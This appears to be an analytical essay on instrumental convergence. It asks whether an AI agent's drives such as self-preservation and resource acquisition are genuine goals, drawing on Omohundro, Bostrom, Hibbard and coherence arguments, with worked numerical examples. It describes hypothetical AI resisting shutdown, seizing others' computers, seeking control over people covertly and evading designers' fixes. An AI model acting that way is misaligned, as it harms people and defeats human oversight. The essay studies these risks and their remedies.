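# Are an AI agent's instrumental goals really goals, or only actions that maximise its utility?

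## Goals, means and utility functions: what the dispute is about

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else the agent wants. Money is an instrumental goal for most people. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually refers to a few such goals, including staying in operation and gathering resources, that many researchers expect capable AI systems to share even when their tasks are very different. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called these tendencies drives in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom called them instrumental goals or instrumental values in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The computer scientist Bill Hibbard rejected both terms in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). In his view, an agent that maximises utility has no implied drives or goals, only actions.

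The standard example is a chess-playing robot whose makers gave it one aim, to win as many games as possible. Suppose a technician reaches for the plug and the robot moves the cord out of his way. One observer could say that the robot has a drive to survive. Another could say that it took the action with the highest expected utility, and that survival as such played no part in its choice. Both are describing the same action, and it is not obvious at first that they disagree.

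### What the robot calculates

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. (Hibbard assigns the numbers to histories instead, a history being the full record of an agent's actions and observations up to some moment. For the chess robot the difference is small.) An action rarely has one certain outcome, so the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

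In a made-up example, the robot's utility is the number of games it wins that evening. Ten games remain, and it would win them all if it kept power. If it keeps playing, there is a 90% chance that the technician pulls the plug before the next game. Moving the cord takes as long as two games but reduces the chance of losing power to 20%.

Carry on playing: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Move the cord: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

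The robot moves the cord, although its utility function contains nothing about electricity, damage or death. If it is unplugged, it scores zero because it wins no games. It would also score zero if it stayed on all night and lost every game.

Repeating this calculation for every situation the robot might meet gives a policy, a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation. If no technician is around, carrying on scores 10 and moving the cord scores 8, so the robot leaves the cord alone. If a technician is around and there are no games left to play, both actions score 0, and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

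That last situation is a good test of whether survival is a final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake (many authors say "terminal goal"). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an agent's final goals to be whatever its ranking of outcomes represents. If the makers had added five points for being switched on at midnight, survival would be part of the ranking, and the robot would guard the cord even with no games left, since 0.8 × 5 is more than 0.1 × 5. For the robot as built, survival is at most an instrumental goal.

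The robot's choice also depends on when the wins come. Formal models often multiply utility by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. With a factor of 0.9, a win one step away counts as 0.9 and a win two steps away as 0.81. With a factor close to zero, the robot would not give up the next two games for the eight after them, so it would leave the cord where it was.

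An agent that plans more than one step ahead has to score situations as well as final outcomes, and defenders of instrumental goals can point to these scores in support of their view. Tarsney draws the agent's choices as a branching tree and gives each later part of the tree a number, the highest expected utility the agent could still reach from there. For the chess robot, "safely plugged in with eight games to go" is worth 8 and "unplugged" is worth 0. The calculation therefore includes a value for staying plugged in, although that value derives entirely from the value of winning and adds nothing to it. Much of the dispute is about whether a derived number of this kind should be called a goal.

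### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008) opens with the chess robot, an example he returned to for years. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that an advanced system will have drives to model its own operation and improve itself, to clarify its goals and write them down as a utility function, and to protect that function, and whatever measures utility, from tampering. It will also have drives to protect itself from harm and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

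A later restatement, Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), sorts the list into four groups. Under self-protection, the chess robot blocks the roboticist who tries to unplug it and kills him if he persists, because a utility function about chess gives it no reason not to murder. It also stores its data redundantly and resists anyone who wants it to play checkers too, since it would then play less chess. Under resource acquisition, it starts by seeking computing power and money for chess books and tutors, and goes as far as robbing banks. The efficiency drives lead it to improve its search algorithm early, because the work is done once and the benefit lasts for the rest of its working life. Self-improvement means redesigning the whole system to increase expected utility.

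Omohundro thought of the drives as a result of maximising utility, not as a second source of motivation alongside the utility function. Maximising expected utility, he wrote, "will cause the creation of the instrumental subgoal" of preventing the unplugging, and he called such subgoals drives because they appear in a wide variety of systems. He compared them to human and animal drives only in that a system acts on them unless something contradicts them. In an article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he called them economic, meaning that a system does not have to obey them but does worse if it doesn't. In the example above, disobeying lowers the expected number of wins by 5.4.

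Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each drive to a conditional. For example, if an agent wants to play chess well and cannot play once it is switched off, it should try to stay on. In this form, a drive is close to advice that follows from a goal and a fact, and it applies to committees, companies and bacteria as much as to machines. It fails for a few goals, such as Omohundro's own example, the goal of turning yourself off.

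All this assumes that advanced systems will maximise expected utility, or come near it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, argues for this with the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He drives in circles, using up time and energy, and ends up no better off by his own preferences. A system able to inspect its own design would want to remove such loops, and if it removed them all, it would behave as a maximiser. Tarsney adopts the assumption but is sceptical of such arguments, and Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), remarks that it may not be obvious that maximisation is a good model of artificial agents. This doubt weakens Hibbard's position at least as much as Omohundro's. The claim that "there is only a utility function and the actions that maximise it" is true of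 agents with that design, but an agent with inconsistent preferences might well contain something more like a drive.

### Bostrom's convergent values

Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what an AI system is likely to pursue even if we don't know its final goal. That goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, since he thinks more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, attaining certain instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

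Bostrom names five instrumental goals. The first is self-preservation, because an agent that survives can keep working towards its final goals. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. The others are cognitive enhancement, technological perfection (better ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values) and resource acquisition. He qualifies most of these. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and the sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock and no longer needs that part.

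One of his examples shows how little motivation the behaviour requires. An agent has the modest goal of making 32 paperclips and has made them. It cannot be quite certain that all 32 meet the specification, so another test would raise expected utility slightly, and the test after that would raise it by even less. If no other action has higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests indefinitely, which would look like greed to an observer.

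In a footnote, Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive". He grants that it is short and evocative, but says it suggests that these goals influence an AI system as psychological drives influence people, through a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. We wouldn't normally say that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return. Yet filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with much else that people want.

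The objection is to a connotation, and Omohundro could have accepted it without changing his argument. It also gives no reason to stop using the word "goal". Someone doing her taxes has the goal of filing a return, and will search the whole house for a missing receipt, even if she doesn't care about tax returns for their own sake.

### Where Hibbard differs

Hibbard wanted to drop the word "goal" too. His mathematical framework contains only a utility function, a model of the environment, and actions chosen to maximise the sum of discounted future utility, so he proposed replacing both older terms with "unintended instrumental actions". He worried that people would otherwise think of these actions as motivations independent of the utility function and possibly in conflict with it.

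Hibbard did not dispute the forecast, and on all three accounts the robot will move the cord. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits Omohundro with the point and repeats the main items on Omohundro's list. It gives its own example of a chess-playing AI that may dismantle the world for material to enlarge its chess brain. It also lists other behaviours, such as keeping secrets, misleading people and making users fall in love with the machine.

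They disagree about what kind of thing they are forecasting. "Action" suggests a particular choice in a particular situation, and Bostrom says he does not predict those, because a superintelligent agent could find ways of pursuing the convergent values that no human would think of. The chess robot might move the cord, charge a spare battery or persuade the technician to leave it on. The prediction that it would find some way to stay on would be correct in each case, and it is hard to say what the three actions have in common without mentioning their purpose. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical treatment of the subject, defines convergence in terms of actions. An action is instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve it, and convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives. This definition covers one action serving many objectives, but Bostrom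 also needs to account for the many actions that can serve one subgoal.

The word "drive" is also misleading. A person told that the robot has a drive to survive would expect it to guard the cord even on the evening when no games are left, but the robot has no reason to do so then.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, allows that all his talk of an AI's goals, fears and reasons could be metaphor, because systems that pursue an objective by complex means will act as if they had such states. If so, the choice of words may not matter much. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, thinks that what sort of thing these goals are is a real question, and one researchers have left largely unexamined. His answer comes from Aristotle. Wood has no tendency towards sleep, but once a carpenter wants to make a sleeping surface from it, that surface has to be stable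 and roughly horizontal. Similarly, once people impose an end on an AI system, certain means become necessary to that end, whether or not anyone specified them.

The choice of words has some bearing on safety, because each suggests a different place to intervene. Describing a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it invites designers to counteract drives one at a time. Omohundro saw that an agent can get around such fixes. In the article on the Self-Aware Systems site, the robot has learned that money buys chess books and that people carry money away from cash machines. If designers give it a revulsion against coming within ten feet of a cash machine, it robs people from just outside that distance. If they teach it that taking things by force is wrong, it hires someone else to do it. Hibbard puts the remedy in the utility function, because one that rises with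 human health and well-being will not motivate an action that lowers them. Omohundro also wanted "prosocial terms" in the utility function, so the two agree more about the remedy than their vocabularies suggest.

The chess robot shows how such a term works. If its utility function subtracts 6 points for interfering with a technician, moving the cord scores 0.4 and carrying on scores 1, so the robot lets him pull the plug even though staying on would still help it win games. Thorstad draws the same distinction in Bostrom's thesis, between the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that agents will pursue them. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

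### Unintended by whom

The phrase "unintended instrumental action" could mean that the designers did not intend the action or that the machine did not. Hibbard uses it in the first sense, for systems that behave in ways their designers did not intend. That sense leaves open whether the machine intended the action. If the manufacturer had wanted its robots to tuck cords away so that people would not trip over them, the robot's calculation and arm movement could be the same, but the movement would be intended. An unintended action can also be foreseen. Fourie writes of behaviours that are predictable but unintended, and any designer who has read Omohundro could predict this one.

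Philosophers who write about intention usually call an effect a means if it is part of the agent's reason for acting, and a side effect if it is not, even if the agent foresaw it. When a woman drives to work, getting the car out of the garage is a means, while the wear on her tyres is a side effect, even though she knows about it. When the robot drags its cord across the floor, the scraping noise is a side effect. Continued power does not seem to be one, because the whole gain from 1 to 6.4 comes from it.

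The robot can therefore intend a movement that its designers did not, in whatever sense a maximiser intends anything. Its resistance to unplugging is a side effect of what the designers did, because they built it to play chess and the resistance was no part of their reason for building it. But on these numbers, continued power is not a side effect of the robot's own choice. If moving the cord did nothing to keep the power on, it would score only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the robot would carry on playing.

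## The machine that computes pi: Hibbard's argument step by step

Hibbard argued against the word "goal" using Bostrom's example of a machine whose only final goal is to compute the digits of pi. The machine may destroy people, without any hostility towards them, because they could interfere with its work and because they own computers it could use. Hibbard agreed that such a machine would be dangerous, but he used the mathematics of his framework to deny that it would have the goal of getting computers.

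### The framework

At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation in return. The sets of possible actions and observations are both finite. Here h is the history so far, ha is that history followed by the action a, and hao is ha followed by the observation o.

A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1. A model of the environment, ρ, supplies the probability ρ(o | ha) that the agent will observe o if it takes action a after history h. The discount factor is γ. Three equations then settle everything the agent does:

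(1) v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the highest v(ha) among the available actions a)

(2) v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

(3) action taken after h = the action a with the highest v(ha)

Equation (1) defines the value of a history as its utility now plus the discounted value of the best next action. Equation (2) defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In equation (3), the agent takes the action with the highest value. Because equations (1) and (2) refer to each other, the agent works through them in turn, considering its own move, then the environment's reply, then its own next move. In his book, Hibbard compares this to treating the world as a giant game of chess. The total value is limited because no step has a utility above 1 and later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9,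 it cannot exceed 10.

The agent learns its model by looking for the program that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs. Suppose a candidate program produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and the observation 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The agent adjusts this figure for the program's length and compares it with the adjusted figures for rival programs. In the pi machine, the belief that more hardware means more digits would be part of this model, so the utility function need not mention hardware.

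### What the machine does

Hibbard gives no figures for the pi machine, so these are made up. Its utility at each step is the number of new digits it computes, scaled to fit between 0 and 1. On its present hardware, its utility is 0.2 per step. It could instead spend one step taking over other people's computers, with a utility of 0 for that step and 0.6 for each step afterwards. The discount factor is 0.9.

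Compute at once: 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.81 × 0.2) + … = 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2.0

Take the hardware first: 0 + (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.81 × 0.6) + … = 0.54 ÷ 0.1 = 5.4

The machine takes the hardware immediately, because that is worth 5.4, while computing for one step first is worth only 0.2 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.06. If the takeover might fail and leave the machine with nothing, equation (2) multiplies the 5.4 by the chance of success, and taking the hardware is still the better plan as long as that chance is above about 37%.

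Now suppose the designers rewrite the utility function so that it penalises harm to people and gives only 0.1 a step for running on stolen computers. Taking the hardware is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 0.9. That is less than 2.0, so the machine keeps computing with the hardware it has. Its unchanged model still predicts that more hardware would produce more digits.

A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. With the original utility function and a factor of 0.2, computing immediately is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and taking the hardware first is worth 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.15. The machine therefore leaves other people's computers alone, although its utility function gives no weight to their owners' interests. The decision changes at a factor of one third, where tripling the speed exactly makes up for the wait.

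### The argument

Hibbard's argument takes up a single paragraph of his 2012 paper. In numbered steps it goes like this:

1. An agent in this framework has a utility function, a model of its environment, and actions that it chooses to maximise the sum of discounted future utility. It has nothing else.
2. Someone might think that instrumental goals exist in some other framework. But John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in 1944 that a utility function can express any preferences that satisfy a few basic axioms.
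3. Equations (1) to (3) maximise the expected value of discounted utility, so for an agent with such preferences any other framework is sub-optimal.
4. The utility function therefore expresses the agent's entire motivation. There are no implied drives or goals, and what Omohundro and Bostrom describe are unintended instrumental actions.

The fifth chapter of Hibbard's book repeats the argument in slightly softer terms. He writes that there are no drives or goals "other than those expressed by the utility function", which allows that a utility function can express goals. He says he prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions", whereas the paper told people to use it. He repeats his warning against imagining motives that conflict with the utility function, and now calls it especially important. An AI system will spy on, lie to or manipulate people only if doing so raises expected utility.

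The pi machine shows what Hibbard was warning against. Take the version with the rewritten utility function and add a separate drive for hardware, worth 0.3 for every step in which the machine holds other people's computers. The theft now scores 0.9 from the utility function and 2.7 from the drive, 3.6 in all, and the machine goes ahead with it. A designer who thought AI systems worked this way would conclude that correcting the utility function was not enough, and would look for the separate drive. A machine that runs on equations (1) to (3) has no such drive. Hibbard is right about that, and the point is useful to designers, although Omohundro never claimed that his drives were independent in this way.

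The claim that such a machine has no further goals is harder to defend. The list in step 1 omits the value v. This is a derived score, like the score for staying plugged in that the chess robot needs when it plans ahead. The utility function u counts digits, so the history in which the machine has just taken the hardware has a utility of 0, but its value is 5.4. Hibbard writes in his book that v can be viewed as another utility function, derived from u. This second function ranks having the hardware above not having it, and the machine acts on that ranking.

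Hibbard could answer that v adds no motivation, since u, the model and the discount factor completely determine it. That is true, but everyone who talks about instrumental goals already accepts it. Showing that a goal is derived from another doesn't show that the agent lacks it.

Hibbard also writes that if AI systems have intentions at all, their intention is simply to maximise the utility function that people designed for them, and that if they don't, the intention belongs to the designers. He wants to show that the designers are responsible either way, and he does, but his argument leaves out the ordinary case in which an agent intends the means as well as the end. The test that showed continued power to be one of the chess robot's means also shows the stolen computers to be one of the pi machine's means. If the computers were useless for computing pi, stealing them would be worth only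 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, against 2.0 for carrying on, so the machine wouldn't steal them.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Hibbard needs the theorem to rule out a framework in which a second motive could exist. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
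- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the two gambles are otherwise the same.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

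The numbers in that function come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose having no computer has a utility of 0 and having the large stolen system has a utility of 1. If the pi machine is indifferent between keeping its present hardware for certain and taking a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the large system and a two-in-three chance of no computer, its present hardware has a utility of one third. Doubling all the numbers, or adding a million to each, would describe the same preferences equally well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, emphasises in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for the reference website Arbital, that arguments of this kind do not establish a separate thing called utility that an agent should pursue in place of the things it already wanted.

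That makes the theorem poor evidence for a claim about what a machine contains. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) distinguishes two meanings of calling an AI system an expected-utility maximiser. People may mean that it has an explicit utility function and calculates with it, or only that it acts as if it did. The theorem supports the second claim but doesn't show how the system works internally.

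The preferences of the machine with the separate appetite for hardware satisfy the axioms, so the theorem guarantees that a single utility function describes them. That function assigns 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 to each step the machine runs on stolen computers. Engineers who opened the machine would still find two parts, and they could remove one and keep the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two motives can be written down as one, but Hibbard needs the stronger claim that the machine only ever had one motive.

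His appeal to optimality in step 3 does not close the gap either. A machine could keep a list of sub-goals that includes "get more hardware" and act on the list exactly when equations (1) to (3) would select the same action. It would achieve as much utility as Hibbard's agent.

No real machine could carry out the calculation in full. Even with only ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories ten steps ahead. Hibbard acknowledges in his book that the framework assumes enough computing power to finish the calculation within a single time step. So the frameworks he calls sub-optimal are only so compared with a procedure that nobody can run. The best procedure that a real machine could run might well break a long task into sub-goals and work towards them.

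Hibbard lists other limits of the framework, which assumes that the agent will act forever, that its utility function never changes, and that nothing in the environment can damage it or spy on it. The last assumption is awkward for his choice of words, because self-protection is one of the main things he wants to redescribe, and an agent that cannot be damaged has nothing to protect itself from. He turns to more flexible frameworks later in the book for that reason.

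### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose the utility function does express the machine's whole motivation. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has objected that we still can't predict the machine's behaviour from that alone, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

Hibbard's construction starts with any policy. It assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which each action so far is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which with a discount factor of 0.9 adds up to 10, the highest possible total. If it departs from the policy even once, it gets 0 at every step from then on. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, whether it computes pi, steals computers and melts them down, or twitches in time with a fixed list of random numbers. The construction works because Hibbard defines utility on histories,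 and a history records every action.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* puts Shah's argument into two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without its behaviour being goal-directed. The research group AI Impacts reaches the same conclusion in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, arguing that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

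Even behaviour that looks irrational can be described as maximising utility. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent has spent three pennies and has an apple again. But all three trades are good ones if its utility function rates a banana at the first moment above an apple at the first moment, a carrot at the second above a banana at the second, and an apple at the third above a carrot at the third.

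"Its utility function is its entire motivation" is true of a machine that takes computers in order to compute pi, but also of one that collects computers for their own sake, since its utility function could simply count computers. If the pi machine has no final goal of owning hardware, that is because its particular utility function counts only digits, not because of the general framework. The machine's decision also depended on a discount factor, which doesn't come from the theorem. Hibbard borrows it from finance, where a dollar of profit next year is worth less than a dollar today.

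Hibbard has a good reply. The objection works when someone picks the utility function after watching the behaviour, but in his designs people write it beforehand. He says in his book that, in the study of ethical AI, utility functions are part of the agent's definition. If engineers build a machine around equations (1) to (3) and give it a function that counts digits, we learn something from being told that it has no other motive. We can predict that it will stop pursuing hardware as soon as hardware no longer produces digits. On this reading, though, the argument depends on how the engineers built this machine, not on von Neumann and Morgenstern. It would not apply to a trained system if nobody had written a utility function into it.

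Bales's more general reply is to consider only the utility functions that an advanced AI system might plausibly have. These may tend to be simple, for instance, because simple functions are easier to compute with, or they may resemble what today's training methods tend to produce. One of his examples is a function that gives 1 for every chess game won, whenever and wherever it is played, with no limit on the number of games. A system with such an open-ended function would probably seek resources and try to survive. The drawback of this approach is that we have to know a good deal about the system before we can conclude anything from the theory.

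Others think the objection is correct but proves less than it seems to. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that the objection is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between having consistent preferences and being goal-directed. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that the reasons to be consistent do push systems towards it.

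One source of such a push is that developers train and select systems for their results, such as digits computed or games won. A system that goes round in circles gets worse results, even if some contrived utility function would rate the circles highly. Selection therefore favours systems whose preferences are about outcomes and are reasonably consistent. But this is a prediction about how people will build machines, which nobody could prove from the axioms.

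### Must an advanced agent satisfy the axioms?

Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose choices don't fit the expected-utility pattern must be giving up something it wants and getting nothing in return. He gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he could have saved more people with less money. If no such swap could improve his spending, he will look as though he had put a fixed price on a life, except where an option was too large for the money he had left. He might, for example, have accepted everything that cost less than $500,000 per life and refused everything that cost more. Yudkowsky points out that Robert need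 not have any such figure in mind.

Robert is also a good example of an instrumental goal, although Yudkowsky does not use him as one. By assumption he doesn't care about money, but his choices still give it a consistent value, because each dollar he spends in one place could have helped to save someone in another. The pi machine values hardware in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.9 and its original utility function, it would give up as many as ten steps of computing to get the extra hardware, since 0.9¹⁰ × 6 is about 2.09 and computing at once is worth 2.0. It would not give up eleven, since 0.9¹¹ × 6 is about 1.88. The consistency that Hibbard relies on to get rid of instrumental goals therefore also gives the hardware an exact derived value, which is useful for predicting what the machine will do.

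Another of Yudkowsky's cases concerns the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second means that 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first.

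To show that the inconsistency can cost money, Yudkowsky adds a switch and a coin toss. The player gets nothing if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player gets a certain $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the toss, A therefore gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so someone with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin then lands tails, A gives a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so the same person pays another penny to move it back to A.

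Garrabrant (2022), in a comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, argues that this example is where the reasoning goes wrong. The player pays the second penny only because, having seen tails, she stops caring about the case in which the coin landed heads. In Garrabrant's view, agents that are stable when they reflect on themselves do not stop caring about possibilities that did not happen. An agent that settled on a plan before the toss and kept to it would leave the switch at B.

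The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, makes a broader complaint in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley went through the theorems people often cite to show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk ending up with something worse than it could have had, and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with a utility function and has nothing in it about losses. Drawing a conclusion about advanced AI from it requires separate arguments that violating each axiom risks such a loss, and those arguments depend on further assumptions.

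Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley describes them as having a preferential gap. The standard argument against such gaps is that they leave you open to a trap. You swap the egg for the album, then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. You don't mind either swap, but you have lost a dollar. Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Since you turned down the egg, you refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If you know which trades are coming and can plan ahead, the policy protects you from every trap of this type and never makes you act against a preference.

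In his book, Hibbard accepts that an agent can still make decisions if its preferences violate continuity or independence. Independence hardly comes up in his framework, because histories that begin with different actions count as different outcomes, so the lotteries attached to two actions never share an outcome. (This fine division of outcomes also allows a utility function to fit any behaviour.) But he holds that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose at all. Thornley's example shows that it doesn't need complete ones. You can pick the egg or the album arbitrarily and still have a gap between them, and no utility function captures the preferences of an agent with gaps.

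Yudkowsky concedes that his own demonstrations are not theorems. He says the real argument behind them is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Thornley replies that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent must have them.

Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects the trap works if the aim is only to predict how a system will behave, though he leaves the question open. He thinks the weak point is continuity. Someone who would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some horror, however tiny, violates continuity but never faces a guaranteed loss.

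Bales also doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid every trap they could avoid. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet companies with boards survive fierce competition. A flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm unless somebody discovers it and can exploit it. Removing the flaw takes effort that might do more good elsewhere, such as in learning how the stock market works. Bales therefore predicts only that the pressure to make AI systems competent will bring them closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations where someone is likely to exploit them.

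Yudkowsky's position is similar. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a machine is much more capable than we are, we may be unable to spot its remaining lapses, and then it makes sense for us to think of it as a maximiser. That seems a good reason to use expected utility to predict what a powerful system will do. It doesn't support a claim about what is inside the system, since many different designs could look equally consistent to us.

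Hibbard recognised that the theorem does not cover all agents. In his 2012 paper he admits that human values do not meet the preconditions for a utility function, and in the book he describes people as having "multiple and often competing drives". So he used the word "drive" for creatures whose motives conflict, and he thought that AI systems built to his equations would not be such creatures. We would have to examine systems built in other ways to find out whether their motives conflict.

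### Agents that seek control

Hibbard does not consistently follow his own advice to think of actions rather than goals. The chapter of his book that gives this advice also describes at length how AI systems would deal with people. He writes that an AI agent "will seek to control other agents", and that it will also seek to avoid being controlled and to keep its efforts at control secret. In ordinary English, to seek control is to have control as a goal. He also mentions a "motivation for being liked, respected and feared".

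Hibbard wrote the book partly for general readers, so it would be unfair to make too much of one verb, but it is hard to see what he could have used instead. In his official terms, he could write that, after many histories, the action with the highest value will be one that leaves other agents with less say over what happens. This longer version still picks out the actions by their result, as any description of the chess robot's various ways of staying on must. In Hibbard's examples, an AI system controls people by not telling them about choices it doesn't want them to make, getting their friends to put pressure on them, and spreading destructive gossip about them.

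Hibbard writes that such actions are too numerous and too subtle for anyone to list them all and prepare a defence against each, and he gives this as a reason to put the remedy in the utility function. It is also a reason to keep a word, such as "goal", for what the actions are aimed at. The owner of a data centre can't list every way the pi machine might get control of her computers, but if she knows that getting control of them is one of its goals, she can disconnect them from the network before it tries.

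## The Othello program: sub-goals stored inside a machine

In 2007, five years before Hibbard's paper, Yudkowsky noticed that instrumental goals have no place in the simplest mathematics of expected utility. In his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he imagines someone deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. The decision requires a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies) and the probability of each outcome given each action. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and 30% without it.

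Give penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Don't give it: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So her brother gives her the penicillin. Most people would say he wants to give it to her, but only as a means. But when Yudkowsky looks for instrumental values in the calculation, he finds that they have "vanished entirely". Each action leads straight to an outcome, with nothing in between for the agent to value. Giving penicillin does have an expected utility, but he insists that this is a different type of quantity from the utility of an outcome. Both are numbers, but they are different things, as wind speed and temperature are.

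Instrumental values reappear once the agent's model includes the steps between action and outcome. Suppose the sister lives if the infection clears and dies if it doesn't. Her brother can first work out what would save her, then what would clear the infection. If the hospital has run out of penicillin, he knows to look for another drug that would clear it.

This works only where the world is regular enough. In Yudkowsky's account, a state B is worth aiming at as a means to C if B tends to lead to C however the agent brings B about. Being inside your car usually helps you get to the supermarket, but not if you got in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. Then the agent should ignore the value it has stored for B and calculate the expected utility of its planned action. He concludes that instrumental value is "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans".

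Much of this anticipates Hibbard's argument, which has the same elements. Yudkowsky too warns against treating instrumental values as if they were independent of final ones. For example, he says it is a mistake to think that an agent which maximised only its genetic fitness would starve unless it also had a final goal of eating. But he kept the concept of instrumental goals, which Hibbard wanted to drop, and placed them in the agent's beliefs about what leads to what.

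Hibbard's equations give every intermediate history a value, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning they allow for instrumental values. But they don't need general categories such as "the infection has cleared" or "more hardware", because an agent with unlimited computing power can work out the value of every history separately. A real machine has to group situations and store an estimate of what each group is worth. Hibbard built one that did this in 1980.

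### A weight for having moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A player moves by placing a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins.

Hibbard loosely based his Othello program on the learning techniques of a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. To judge a board position, Hibbard's program measured several features, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. Hibbard supplied the features, and the program learned the weights. A feature that made no difference to winning would end up with a weight of zero.

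The program improved greatly when he added a feature equal to the number of moves it could make minus the number its opponent could make. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it. People who played against it often had only one or two legal moves, and it could force them into poor ones.

The rules of Othello give no credit for having moves available, and winning was the program's only aim, so having moves was a means. It was also a convergent means, because a player with many options can usually find a good one, whatever counts as good, while a player with one option has to take it. Having more moves would probably also help in a version of the game where the player with fewer discs wins. Hibbard concludes more generally that an agent that maximises utility will act to increase its own future options and reduce those of its competitors.

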